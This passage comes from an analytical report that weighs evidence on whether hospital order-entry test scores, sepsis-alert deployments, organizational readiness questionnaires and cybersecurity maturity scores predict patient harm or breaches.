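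Scores have continued to rise since 2018, and Co and colleagues put the recent average at about 75%. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 88% of hospitals met Leapfrog's order-entry standard in 2024, up from 65.6% in 2018, and TechTarget gives 90% for 2025. These are pass rates, and the 2018 rate only coincidentally matches the average score that Classen and colleagues found for that year. To meet the standard, a hospital must pass the test and have clinicians enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders by computer. With 90% of hospitals meeting it, the standard can now identify only the weakest tenth, although the underlying scores still distinguish among the others.

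Public ratings may have contributed to the rise. Holmgren and Bates studied 1,183 hospitals that took the test in both 2017 and 2018. In 2017 the top rating required a score of 50%, and hospitals just below that line should have been much like those just above it. Yet over the next year, the hospitals that narrowly missed the top rating improved by 8.4 percentage points more than those that narrowly earned it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 16.8 points. The study found no sign that these hospitals had raised their scores by switching on warnings indiscriminately, since warnings about harmless drug pairs didn't increase. The 2017 scores also didn't bunch just above the line, unlike the pollution readings in Gujarat, which bunched just below the legal limit. But the 50% line was new that year, so hospitals had little chance to aim for it.

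### Predicting a score without a test

A regulator who judged hospitals by type to avoid thousands of site tests would misjudge many of them. Relias Media's *Leapfrog Group Finds Hospitals Implementing Safety Systems but Not Fully Utilizing* cites Leapfrog's 2019 report, in which 68% of urban hospitals met the order-entry standard, compared with 47% of rural ones, and 72% of teaching hospitals met it, compared with 62% of others. If the regulator admitted every urban hospital and refused every rural one, it would admit the 32% of urban hospitals that fell short and refuse the 47% of rural hospitals that met the standard.

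Someone has to examine how each hospital has set up the software, because neither a test of the product nor a quick description of the hospital identifies most of the hospitals with weak warnings. This supports assessing deployers, but it supports site tests more clearly than readiness indices. Neither Co and colleagues nor Classen and colleagues measured how well hospitals managed their software, how competent their staff were, or what digital maturity level they had reached. Any of these might predict the scores better than size or teaching status does. But they would have to predict well to be worth measuring, because a small team can run the Leapfrog test in half a day.

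The test is easy to run partly because the warnings follow fixed rules and each dangerous order has a known right answer. Co and colleagues expect AI-based drug warnings to vary even more between hospitals, because local data differ and a system's performance can drift as its inputs change. They want hospitals to run a similar test on AI drug-ordering tools at least once a year.

### Scores and injuries

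The Leapfrog score is a process measure. It shows whether the software gave a warning, but not whether a doctor would have heeded it or whether deaths rose or fell after the hospital introduced order entry. It also excludes warnings that go only to pharmacists, so a hospital with excellent pharmacists may be safer than its score suggests. Classen and colleagues reply that the scenarios include real cases in which patients were harmed even though a pharmacist had reviewed the order.

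There is little evidence on actual injuries. Holmgren and Bates noted in 2021 that the most recent study to compare scores with injury rates dated from 2013. That study, by Leung and colleagues, covered 1,000 adult admissions to five community hospitals between October 2008 and September 2010. Each 5% increase in a hospital's score was associated with a 43% lower rate of preventable drug injuries (95% confidence interval 12% to 63%), or about four fewer injuries per 100 admissions (about one to seven).

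Later accounts often make this result sound more certain or more general than it is. Co and colleagues quote the 43% and Classen and colleagues quote the four injuries per 100 admissions, so a reader could mistake one result for two. Classen and colleagues also describe the study as covering "many hospitals". AHRQ PSNet's *Relationship between medication event rates and the Leapfrog computerized physician order entry* (2014), a summary from a US government health research agency, concludes that systems that pass the test "are likely to successfully prevent medication errors". The Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) tells employers that hospitals that have full order entry and pass the test are less likely to make ordering errors.

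Five hospitals are too few to support such broad claims. A thousand patients may be enough for a rough estimate of each hospital's injury rate, but the study had only five scores to compare with those rates. If the high-scoring hospitals also had more nurses or better pharmacists, those differences could explain the result, and a single unusual hospital could create or hide a pattern. The study also compared different hospitals over the same period, so it can't show that raising a hospital's score would reduce patient injuries.

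The 43% reduction can't hold over a wide range of scores either. If it did, a hospital that raised its score by 30 points would have about 97% fewer preventable drug injuries. Warnings at the time of ordering couldn't prevent that many, since some injuries happen when a nurse gives the wrong drug or dose after a correct order.

When Leung and colleagues also counted errors that could have injured a patient but didn't, they found no statistically significant link with the test score. Good warnings should reduce dangerous orders whether or not those orders injure anyone, so a real effect should have appeared here too, although a study of five hospitals could easily have missed it. The injury result is still a reason to prefer a hospital that scores 80% to one that scores 40%, other things being equal, but it isn't precise enough for a regulator to estimate how many injuries a 60% pass mark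 would prevent.

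## Studies of clinical software and AI rollouts

Studies of rollouts come closer than the Leapfrog test to showing what happens to patients once staff use the software every day. In most, researchers compare deaths or treatment delays before and after a hospital switches a system on. In others, they interview staff or watch them work.

### Order entry at three children's hospitals

At a children's hospital in Pittsburgh, the death rate among patients transferred from other hospitals rose from 2.8% to 6.57% after the hospital installed a commercial order-entry system. Han, Carcillo and Venkataraman (2005), in *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation of a commercially sold computerized physician order*, compared the 13 months before the change with the 5 months after it. After adjusting for other influences on mortality, they found that the odds of death were 3.28 times as high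 with the new system, compared with about 2.4 times as high based on the raw percentages. Staff also took longer to enter an order than to write one by hand.

A children's hospital in Seattle then installed the same product. Before the launch, its leaders worked with Pittsburgh's to identify what had gone wrong there. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) reports that, in response, Seattle gave clinicians standard sets of orders that they could enter quickly, kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency, and stressed that doctors and nurses still had to talk face to face. The study found no change in deaths in the intensive care unit over the next 13 months.

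Stanford's children's hospital launched computerized order entry in November 2007. Longhurst, Parast and Sandborg found that the hospital's adjusted monthly death rate fell by 20%, which they estimate could mean 36 fewer deaths over 18 months. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 40%, so the true effect could be close to zero.

| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Commercial product | Same product as Pittsburgh | Commercial product with the hospital's own changes |
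| Patients counted | Children transferred from other hospitals | Intensive care patients | All inpatients except obstetric ones |
| Time after launch | 5 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Deaths | Rose from 2.8% to 6.57% | No change found | Fell by 20% after adjustment |

The Stanford study's abstract doesn't name the vendor. Even if all three hospitals bought from the same company, Stanford had modified what it bought and launched it two years after the Pittsburgh paper came out, so its software differed from Pittsburgh's. Only the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies allow a comparison of one product at two hospitals.

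That comparison gives only limited evidence that the extra precautions mattered, because Seattle never tried the software without them and the two hospitals could differ in many other ways. The studies also counted different patients. Pittsburgh's five months didn't cover every season, and a bad winter for infections could have raised deaths in ways the adjustment missed. Hospitals that see a dramatic change are also more likely to publish it.

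Stanford's result has a different weakness because its "before" period lasted almost seven years, during which treatment may have been improving anyway. If deaths had been falling steadily by 5% a year, comparing later deaths with the average for those years would show a drop of almost 20% even if the software did nothing, unless the adjustment removed the trend. The hospital also introduced electronic nursing records at the same time as the software. A study that compared each hospital with similar ones that hadn't yet installed the software would avoid most of these problems.

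The studies count against the idea that the product itself was deadly, since Seattle should then have seen a rise in deaths too. Poor implementation could plausibly have caused harm, because a child in shock needs drugs within minutes and slow ordering could delay them. Seattle took precautions against such delays. It's therefore reasonable to believe that poor implementation contributed to the deaths in Pittsburgh, but the studies can't show how much.

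Before launch, an assessor could have checked Seattle's precautions, for example by asking a nurse to obtain an emergency drug without using the software. But before the Pittsburgh deaths, an assessor would have had little reason to include this test. Both hospitals might well have passed a general assessment of staffing and leadership.

*The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a meta-analysis of hospital studies in adults, found about half as many preventable drug injuries with order entry as with paper (risk ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). Only six studies measured those injuries, and 13 of the 16 studies in the wider analysis were before-and-after comparisons. Even if order entry reduces injuries on average, it could still cause serious harm at a badly prepared hospital.

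### Two versions of Epic's sepsis model

Researchers studying sepsis alarms have compared many more sites, but mostly on accuracy rather than deaths. The usual measure is again the area under the curve (AUROC).

Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) report in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* that version 1 of Epic's sepsis model caught 33% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, at the alarm setting studied there, and that only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. They pooled that study with two others, covering 11 sites in all, and got an average AUROC of 0.65, well below Epic's own figures. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites validations of version 1 with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

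Patel and colleagues found similar inconsistency in four other Epic tools, including one that predicts readmissions and one that predicts missed appointments. For each of the five tools, at least 93% of the variation in accuracy between sites reflected real differences rather than chance. The researchers advise hospitals to run a tool silently on their own patients before using it. According to national surveys, many hospitals skip this step.

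Version 2 did better, with an AUROC from 0.82 to 0.92 in the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. Version 1, which they kept running in the background on the same patients, scored from 0.65 to 0.84. The health systems hadn't changed how staff responded to alerts, so the gain came from the model. The hospitals' own tuning may still explain part of the gain, but Wong and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from that of the new design.

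According to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2 of the sepsis alarm in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still used version 1. A regulator could therefore learn a lot about a hospital's alarm by asking which version the hospital runs. That question takes little effort to ask, so a readiness score would be worth collecting only if it were more informative than the answer.

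Even version 2 produces many false alarms. Staff checking every score above the alarm setting would have to check 21 to 35 of them, depending on the hospital, to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours after the first one. Wong and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the number of alerts but didn't make the remaining ones more accurate. They didn't test whether the model saved lives.

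### Differences that a hospital can't control

Some of the variation between sites would remain even if every hospital were equally well run, because sepsis is more common at some hospitals than at others. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients and use the same alarm, which catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. At the first hospital, 2% of patients develop sepsis, so the alarm correctly flags 12 patients and wrongly flags 98. At the second, 7% develop sepsis, so it correctly flags 42 and wrongly flags 93. About 11% of flagged patients have sepsis at the first hospital and 31% at the second. The lowest and highest sepsis rates in the study by Wong and colleagues were 2.2% and 7.1%.

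The mix of patients also affects how well the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it. Patel and colleagues report that version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in one US network. The two lowest scores came from the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and the two highest came from hospitals where 4% to 5% did. Across all nine, the sepsis rate accounts for about 64% of the variation in AUROC, although that pattern depends mostly on the two lowest-scoring hospitals. This is probably because hospitals with a lot of sepsis treat sicker patients, whose other illnesses can look like sepsis.

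Patel and colleagues argue that hospitals must choose their own alarm settings because the same setting performs differently at different sites. The advice is sound, but one of their examples doesn't support it. They compare two studies of version 1 at the same setting, in which 12% and 8% of alarms were correct, but their table shows that both studies took place at the University of Michigan. The difference must come from the period, the patients or the study methods. Their other example compares how a tool for predicting death performed in cancer patients and in older people generally, which is also a difference in patients.

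In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested Duke's sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, on records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments run by Summa Health in Ohio. The model had not been trained on Summa's data, yet its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. This doesn't show that it is better than Epic's model, because the two studies defined sepsis differently. With the alarm threshold set so that one in five alarms would be correct, Sepsis Watch would have caught 76% of cases at the largest department, in Akron. It would have caught only 27% at a standalone department in Green, even though its AUROC was highest there. Sepsis was probably rarer in Green, which makes it harder to limit false alarms without missing cases.

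A regulator who ranked hospitals by the accuracy of their sepsis alarms would therefore be ranking them partly by which patients they treat. The regulator could judge hospitals more fairly by comparing each one with others that treat similar patients, or by checking whether it has measured its own results and responded to them.

### Differences that a hospital can control

Hospitals control the alert setting. In Akron, the lowest setting that Valan and colleagues describe would have produced 147 alerts a day, only 2% of them correct. A higher setting would have produced 29 a day, 20% of them correct, and still caught 84% of cases. A hospital that chose the lower setting would run a greater risk of alert fatigue.

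Hospitals also decide whether to tune the model, though small ones have less choice. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends tuning version 2 on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits. The smallest of Summa's departments had 12,737 visits in two years, so on its own it would need more than five years to reach that number. It could pool its data with the rest of Summa, but an independent hospital of that size couldn't. A gate that required local tuning might exclude small hospitals because they have too few visits.

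*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* gives the fullest account of a careful rollout, that of Sepsis Watch at Duke. The team ran the system silently for three months, and clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases to check the alarm setting. They decided that one nurse should get no more than four high-risk alerts an hour, and chose a setting with that limit in mind. The nurses practiced on invented patients. In the four weeks before launch, staff spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the nurses who would receive the alerts and the emergency doctors they would call, because the two groups had rarely worked together.

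Duke also corrected problems after launch. At first, the nurses passed messages to a charge nurse, who was supposed to relay them to the bedside nurse. The team found this didn't work well, so the nurses began calling the bedside nurse directly. A committee of doctors, nurses and managers approved such changes and received weekly figures on how many patients got antibiotics and blood tests on time.

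All this took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four people working full time for a year, not counting students and trainees. The paper reports no patient outcomes, so it can't show that the effort improved care. Eleven of its authors are named as inventors of the model, which Duke licensed to the company Cohere Med, and three of the Summa study's authors work for that company. The Summa researchers used only past records, so their study shows that the model can transfer to another hospital but doesn't show whether Duke's way of working can.

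The best comparison of how organizations respond to alerts comes from England. Lazzarino (2024), in *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts*, reports on interviews with 22 staff at three hospital trusts and 12 observation sessions at two of them. Two of the trusts used the same record system, which staff at both found awkward, but they used their sepsis alerts differently:

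- One had a special sepsis team, but the team worked only during office hours, and its two nurses had been in their posts for eight or nine months. Some staff complained that the system gave too many alerts, and busy emergency staff couldn't always act on them promptly.
- The other had a nurse-led emergency team available day and night. It had removed many pop-up alerts, and staff from different professions had met weekly to adjust the sepsis alert during its introduction. Staff there made better use of it.

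Both trusts had run sepsis campaigns with competitions, training videos and appointed champions, so an assessor who counted such activities would have scored them about the same. The third trust had paid less attention to sepsis and would have scored lower, yet its staff responded well to a simple alert that didn't interrupt them. It too had an emergency team available day and night. This suggests that an assessor should ask who will answer alerts at night before asking about policies and campaigns.

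The evidence for that is limited. The study used interviews and observation, rather than treatment times or deaths, to assess how well staff used the alerts. The trusts used different sepsis alerts, which may explain some of the difference. All three were large, well-funded university hospitals, and the study included no junior doctors, who may need the alerts most.

American studies report similar problems. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* describes alerts at one academic medical center that fit poorly with clinicians' work and that clinicians don't trust. In *From feedback to action*, a study of sepsis care in emergency departments, staff reported heavy workloads and said they had become less sensitive to alerts.

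It can be hard to tell from outside whether staff still take a system's alerts seriously. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* followed a pediatric intensive care unit at C.S. Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan. After each alert, staff were supposed to complete a second check and, if they were still worried, meet at the bedside. In one three-month period, 895 alerts led to 503 completed checks and 40 bedside meetings. In the same months a year later, 925 alerts led to 532 checks but only 12 meetings. An auditor who counted only completed checks would have missed the drop in meetings. Staff may have lost confidence in the alerts, or fewer children may have been seriously ill.

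A hospital's well-designed response to alerts may partly make up for a weaker model. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model (2025)* examined two emergency departments where an alert prompted nurses and doctors to discuss the child. The model was less accurate than its vendor had reported, but after it was introduced, children with sepsis got fluids about 17 minutes sooner. They also got antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though that difference could be due to chance.

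The death rate among children with sepsis fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could also be chance. The departments identified more sepsis after the change. If the extra cases were mild ones that staff would previously have missed, the death rate would fall without anyone being saved. Sepsis deaths per 100,000 total visits fell only from about 16.8 to 15.7. This is another before-and-after study, so it can't rule out other causes of the faster treatment either.

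*Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a systematic review, lists 14 barriers and 26 helpful factors that teams reported when introducing these models. The most common helpful factor was frequent communication with staff. About 90% of the items were not specific to sepsis, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a general readiness index for clinical AI. But two teams supplied 80% of the reports of helpful factors, and a team that succeeds will naturally credit what it did. The list is a good source of questions for an assessor, but it doesn't show which answers predict success.

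### Readiness scores and what followed

None of the order-entry or sepsis studies described here scored hospitals' readiness before launch and then checked whether the higher-scoring hospitals did better. The nearest evidence comes from implementation science, the study of how organizations take up new practices. Researchers have developed dozens of readiness questionnaires, most of them for new treatments or services rather than AI.

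These questionnaires are also narrower than the readiness index described earlier. *Organizational readiness for change* (Caci, Nyantakyi and colleagues, 2025) defines readiness as the "psychological and behavioral preparedness" of an organization's members. A typical questionnaire asks staff whether they are committed to a change and feel able to make it. Some also ask about money and staffing, but the answers are still opinions. Staff could feel confident about a change even if their hospital has no one to answer alerts at night.

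Caci and colleagues reviewed 47 health care studies that measured readiness alongside other factors. Forty of them measured it only once, and few connected it to what happened later. In one study they discuss, readiness scores didn't predict whether US veterans' facilities introduced services for Native American veterans. In another, higher scores went with greater use of proven treatments for addiction. The two studies used different questionnaires, so it's hard to know whether readiness worked differently or the researchers measured different things. Caci and colleagues conclude that the role of readiness "remains unclear" and that the assumption that it matters needs reevaluation.

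Some individual results should worry a regulator. In a study of nine pediatric rheumatology practices, those still preparing for the change scored highest, while those that had started or dropped out scored low. People may feel most ready before they discover how hard the work is. Several studies found that managers gave higher scores than other staff, although other studies found no difference. If a hospital's leaders fill in the form, its score may be high partly because they see little of the daily work.

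*The relationship between baseline Organizational Readiness to Change Assessment subscale scores* (Hagedorn and Heideman, 2010) reports a very small test of the kind a safety gate would need. Eleven addiction clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs joined a program to introduce eight practices for preventing and treating hepatitis, such as routine testing and vaccination. Six weeks before the training, each team leader answered questions about the evidence for the practices and the clinic's culture, leadership and resources. The researchers later counted how many of the eight practices each clinic had in place.

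Of the nine clinics that provided results, the four with at least six of the practices had scored higher beforehand on leadership culture and on whether the changes suited patients. They had also scored higher on five other scales, but those differences weren't statistically significant.

The result is promising, but there are several reasons not to rely on it:

- The team leaders who gave the readiness scores also reported the results, so an optimistic leader could have raised both.
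- The researchers compared many scales, which makes it more likely that some differences arose by chance.
- The two missing clinics may have been the ones that struggled.
- The final follow-up came after one month at one clinic and after six months at others.
- The count included practices that a clinic already had before the training, so a high score may have reflected past success.

The study also measured whether clinics adopted the practices, not whether fewer patients got hepatitis. This matters for a safety gate because a hospital that is very ready to adopt an AI system may adopt a bad one quickly.

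Later work has made only modest progress. Livet, Blanchard and Richard (2022), in *Readiness as a precursor of early implementation outcomes*, call the evidence for readiness "sparse". They studied seven clinics, and the outcomes they tried to predict were also staff opinions, such as whether staff found a new service acceptable and intended to adopt it. *A multi-site study of implementing a school-based health promotion intervention in Sweden* found that readiness correlated strongly with such opinions when staff reported both at the start. That may only mean that people who like a plan also feel ready for it. The study didn't test whether readiness predicted how faithfully the schools later carried out the program.

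A regulator would also need a pass mark. *Organizational readiness for implementing change*, which presents one widely used questionnaire, leaves open whether an organization should reach a minimum level of readiness before it starts. *Unpacking organizational readiness for change (2020)*, a review of the available questionnaires, found that researchers typically tailored them to one program or setting. Tailoring makes a questionnaire more useful to the organization concerned, but a regulator couldn't easily compare two hospitals' scores on different questionnaires.

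The move from version 1 to version 2 of Epic's model would allow a much better test. Outside assessors could score organizations before they upgrade, checking night staffing and alarm settings as well as asking for opinions. Researchers could then compare treatment times and deaths across dozens of organizations, adjusting for differences in patients and in the model's performance at each site, to see whether the scores helped predict those outcomes.

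## Maturity scores compared with breaches and patient harm

In computer security, researchers can compare the scores of hundreds or thousands of organizations with records of attacks. Companies have filled in security questionnaires for years, insurers keep records of claims, and US law requires hospitals to disclose breaches of patient data. A security score resembles an AI readiness index because both are meant to assess whether an organization has put sensible precautions in place and keeps them working. However, the security scores don't cover AI, and the harm is usually a break-in rather than an injured patient.

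### How a security score adds up

At level 2 of the US defense program for contractors, an assessor starts from 110 points, the number of requirements, and subtracts 5, 3 or 1 for each one the contractor hasn't met. The federal rule sets larger deductions for gaps that could allow more damage. A contractor that doesn't ask for a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone, loses 5 points. It loses 3 if it asks only administrators and people logging in remotely. The possible deductions add up to far more than 110, so a badly protected contractor can score below zero.

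A contractor with at least 88 points can get a conditional pass for 180 days while it fixes the rest, but with few exceptions the remaining gaps must be worth one point each. A contractor that scores 95 because of 15 one-point gaps may therefore pass, while one that scores 105 because of a single five-point gap fails. The Energy Department's model is stricter about the basics, since one partly implemented practice can keep a company at level 0. Experts decided which gaps matter most in both schemes, but that doesn't establish whether the scores track break-ins.

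### More precautions, more attacks

The most careful attempt to answer this question, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, used an Israeli government survey of private firms with more than ten employees, outside finance, health, education and agriculture. The statistics bureau sent it to 2,500 firms in 2020 and 2021, and 81% replied because the law required an answer. The survey asked which of 20 precautions each firm used and whether the firm had needed to handle an attack in the past 12 months. The study covers the 993 firms that knew of a 2017 government directive on cyber defense. On average, these firms used 15 of the 20 precautions, and 46% had handled an attack.

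Firms with more precautions had more attacks. After adjusting for size, industry and internet use, each extra precaution was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of having handled an attack. The researchers also identified six basic precautions: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor login, malware detection, encryption, and software that its maker still supports. Having all six was associated with a 9.5-percentage-point higher chance of having handled an attack.

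Gandal and colleagues attribute this mainly to timing. The survey asked what protection a firm currently used and what attacks it had suffered over the past year, so a firm that bought protection after an attack appears to have been well protected when it was attacked. Firms that expect attacks also buy more protection.

To get around this, the study uses an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how many precautions a firm takes but has no other connection with whether it suffers an attack. A lottery that gave some firms free security software would be ideal. The researchers used a firm's statement that it had fully followed the 2017 directive, which 384 of the 993 firms made. The directive came out about two years before the attacks in the survey, so these firms had probably taken their precautions beforehand. The calculation then has three steps, each adjusted for the kind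 of firm:

1. Compare precautions. Firms that followed the directive were 15.4 points more likely to have all six basic precautions.
2. Compare attacks. The published results imply that these firms were about 5.8 points less likely to have handled one.
3. Divide the second difference by the first. If the extra precautions account for all the missing attacks, having all six cuts the chance of an attack by 5.8 ÷ 15.4, or 38 points.

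The estimated effect on the chance of an attack has reversed, from an increase of 9.5 percentage points to a decrease of 38. The riskiest firms were large, had high revenue, sold online and used cloud services. For them, the six precautions would cut the chance of an attack from 80% to 42%. When all 20 precautions are counted, the same method gives an estimated drop from 81% to 58% for these firms if they move from 13 precautions to 18.

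### How good is the instrument?

The estimated 38-point reduction is very uncertain even if the method is sound. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. The paper calls the result statistically significant at a p-value of 0.09, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The p-value falls below 0.05 only with a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that precautions make attacks more likely.

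Gandal and colleagues treat a firm's statement that it followed the directive, which is more than 140 pages long, as a sign of vigilance rather than as literally true. The larger doubt is about their argument that vigilance affects attacks only through the precautions. That seems unlikely, because a vigilant firm probably also configures its software with more care and chooses its suppliers better, and a yes-or-no list of 20 items can't capture all of that. The third step credits the whole difference in attacks to the six basic precautions in one version of the analysis and to the total number of precautions in the other, so the two versions can't both be exactly right.

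The unadjusted figures show why this matters. Each cell gives the share of firms that had handled an attack.

| | Followed the directive fully | Followed it partly or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Has all six basic precautions | 47% | 65% |
| Lacks at least one | 38% | 41% |

Among firms with all six precautions, those that had followed the directive handled far fewer attacks. Gandal and colleagues attribute this to timing, because many of the other firms would have bought their protection after an attack. But the gap would also appear if vigilant firms were safer for reasons unrelated to the six precautions.

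The answers also come from the firms themselves. A security manager who has just dealt with an attack might hesitate to report full compliance with the directive. That alone would mean fewer attacks among the firms that reported it. The study argues that if some firms followed the directive because of an attack, its estimate would be too small. That is probably right, but it doesn't address the other doubts.

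The survey counted any attack that the firm's security staff had to handle, including failed attempts, rather than only breaches. Only about a tenth of the firms that had handled an attack reported any harm. Firms with good monitoring notice more attempts, so this count may hide some of the benefit of good security.

The study makes it more plausible that basic precautions work, though the 42% deserves little weight. The simple correlation is more troubling for a safety gate, because a regulator sees how many precautions a firm has but not when or why it adopted them. A regulator who ranked these firms by their precautions would have put the more frequently attacked ones at the top. Scoring the firms before the attacks might have produced a better ranking.

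### Hospitals that bought more security

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and counted the security technologies each one used, from firewalls and encryption to fingerprint readers. Hospitals with more of these technologies had more breaches. At the start of the period, each extra technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach. Because the records show which year a hospital had each technology, the study could also compare one year's technology with later years' breaches, and one year's breaches with later technology. The results hardly changed, so buying protection after a breach doesn't seem to explain the pattern here.

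The way the study counted breaches might explain this result. When a hospital chain had a breach, the researchers counted every hospital in the chain as breached, reasoning that most chains keep a shared index of patients. One breach at a chain of 50 hospitals therefore counted 50 times. They found 515 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010, while an earlier study by Kwon and Johnson had found 234 in the same databases. If large chains also buy more security technology, this counting method will make the technology look harmful.

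Angst and colleagues favor another explanation, that some hospitals adopt technology for show ("symbolic" adopters) while others build it into their daily work ("substantive" ones). This would be the paperwork problem again, except that the hospitals actually bought the technology. But the researchers didn't observe how any hospital used its technology. They used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their breaches changed over the years, and identified the group whose breaches rose steeply as the symbolic one. Smaller, older and for-profit hospitals were more likely to be in it. Since breaches defined the groups, the steep rise isn't evidence that adopting technology for show leads to breaches. Even among the "substantive" hospitals, having more technology wasn't associated with fewer breaches.

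Kwon and Johnson studied 2,386 hospitals over five years and reached a more hopeful result. Johnson reports in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data* that investments made before any breach were associated with lower failure rates than investments made in response to one. The comparison is somewhat biased toward early investors, because a hospital that invests after a breach may still have whatever made it an easy target.

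They also found, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, that early investments hospitals made voluntarily were associated with better results than those made under outside pressure. The summary suggests that a hospital facing a mandate may work to satisfy it instead of studying its own threats. A safety gate is also outside pressure, so a practice that protected hospitals that chose it may not work as well for organizations required to adopt it.

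*Where is IT in Information Security*, a study of 260 US-listed companies over eight years, also found that spending on security measures alone may not prevent breaches, and argues that companies need greater awareness of threats as well. According to Gandal and colleagues, the study estimated awareness by counting security-related words in companies' regulatory filings. A careful legal department could include those words regardless of how secure the company's network is.

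None of these studies used a maturity level, but an industry survey of 1,200 large organizations did, and it found little difference between the most advanced organizations and the others. The research company ThoughtLab asked how far each organization had applied the cybersecurity framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Help Net Security's *10 best practices to reduce the probability of a material breach* reports that the most advanced organizations averaged 0.76 material breaches in 2021, compared with 0.81 for the others. They took 119 days to detect a breach, compared with 132.

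The article presents this as a reason to take maturity "to the highest level". But a difference of 0.05 breaches a year means one fewer breach a year for every 20 organizations. Even if the survey had split evenly into advanced organizations and others, the best case for detecting a difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. With that even split, a regulator who admitted only the advanced half would lower the average number of breaches per organization by about 3%.

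### What insurers' claims add

Insurers have a more direct reason to learn which companies will get hacked, and they can check their predictions against claims. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, from a group that sells insurance services and security advice, matched clients' questionnaires with incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each question, it divided the percentage of companies answering no that had an incident by the percentage of companies answering yes that had one. A result of 2 means that companies without the precaution were twice as likely to have an incident.

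| Precaution | Companies that had it | Incident rate without it ÷ rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Software keeps secure settings in force on company systems | 96% | 5.58 |
| Company controls who has administrator rights on desktop computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Advanced protection on individual computers | 82% | 2.23 |
| Aims to fix high-severity software flaws within a week | 24% | 2.19 |
| Sends staff fake phishing emails at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |
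| Aims to fix critical software flaws within a week | 53% | 1.57 |

The precaution in the first row would make an unusually good gate if the result held up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 companies apply, 960 of them have the precaution, and 3% of those 960 have an incident within the year. That is about 29 incidents. If the other 40 companies have incidents at 5.58 times that rate, they add about 7. A regulator that refused those 40 would avoid nearly a fifth of all incidents while turning away 4% of applicants. It would wrongly refuse about five companies for each incident avoided. But the figure of 5.58 depends on very few companies. With 4 incidents among the 40 instead of 7, it would be about 3.3.

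Marsh McLennan describes these ratios as the effect of each precaution, but that claim is too strong because it examined each precaution separately. A company that lacks secure settings may also lack backups, staff and money. The two rows about software flaws suggest that such other differences affect the ratios. Promising to fix high-severity flaws quickly goes with a larger difference than promising the same for critical flaws, which are more dangerous, most likely because only very diligent companies make the first promise. The questions also ask about a target, and a company can set a target of a week and regularly miss it.

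Insurers have long favored multifactor login, but its link to incidents depended on where companies required it. Companies that required it for administrators had slightly more incidents than those that didn't (a ratio of 0.85), as did companies that required it for their most sensitive systems (0.84). Companies that required it for remote access had somewhat fewer (1.25). Only those that required it in all three places did clearly better (1.44). An assessor who asks whether a company "uses multifactor login" will therefore learn little, because nearly every company will say yes. The defense program deducts less for partial coverage, which gives some credit for a step that made little difference in these data.

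These questionnaires already work as a gate, because a company that lacked one of Marsh's 12 key precautions risked being refused insurance. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that between Marsh's 2023 and 2025 studies, the share of companies with advanced protection on their computers rose from 82% to 91%, and the share with deadlines for fixing critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%. Having these precautions therefore no longer distinguishes a company from most others. The questionnaires can't show whether many companies really improved or just learned which answers insurers want.

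The remaining difference between companies is how thoroughly they apply a precaution. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25% of computers with advanced protection was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. Among companies with multifactor login, those using a phishing-resistant version were 9% less likely to have a breach. Companies that regularly rehearse their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious incident.

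The last result is odd, because a rehearsal prepares staff to respond after a break-in. Marsh suggests that planning encourages good habits elsewhere. Well-run companies may also be more likely to rehearse. The 13% difference is small. If 50 in every 1,000 companies that didn't rehearse had a serious incident, about 43 or 44 in every 1,000 that did rehearse would have one.

### Scores from outside

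An assessor can also measure some of an organization's security from the internet, without asking the organization anything. Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, trained a program to predict incidents from badly configured networks and from malicious traffic, such as spam, sent by an organization's own machines. They tested it against more than 1,000 reported incidents from 2013 and 2014. The program flagged 90% of the organizations that went on to have an incident and 10% of those that didn't.

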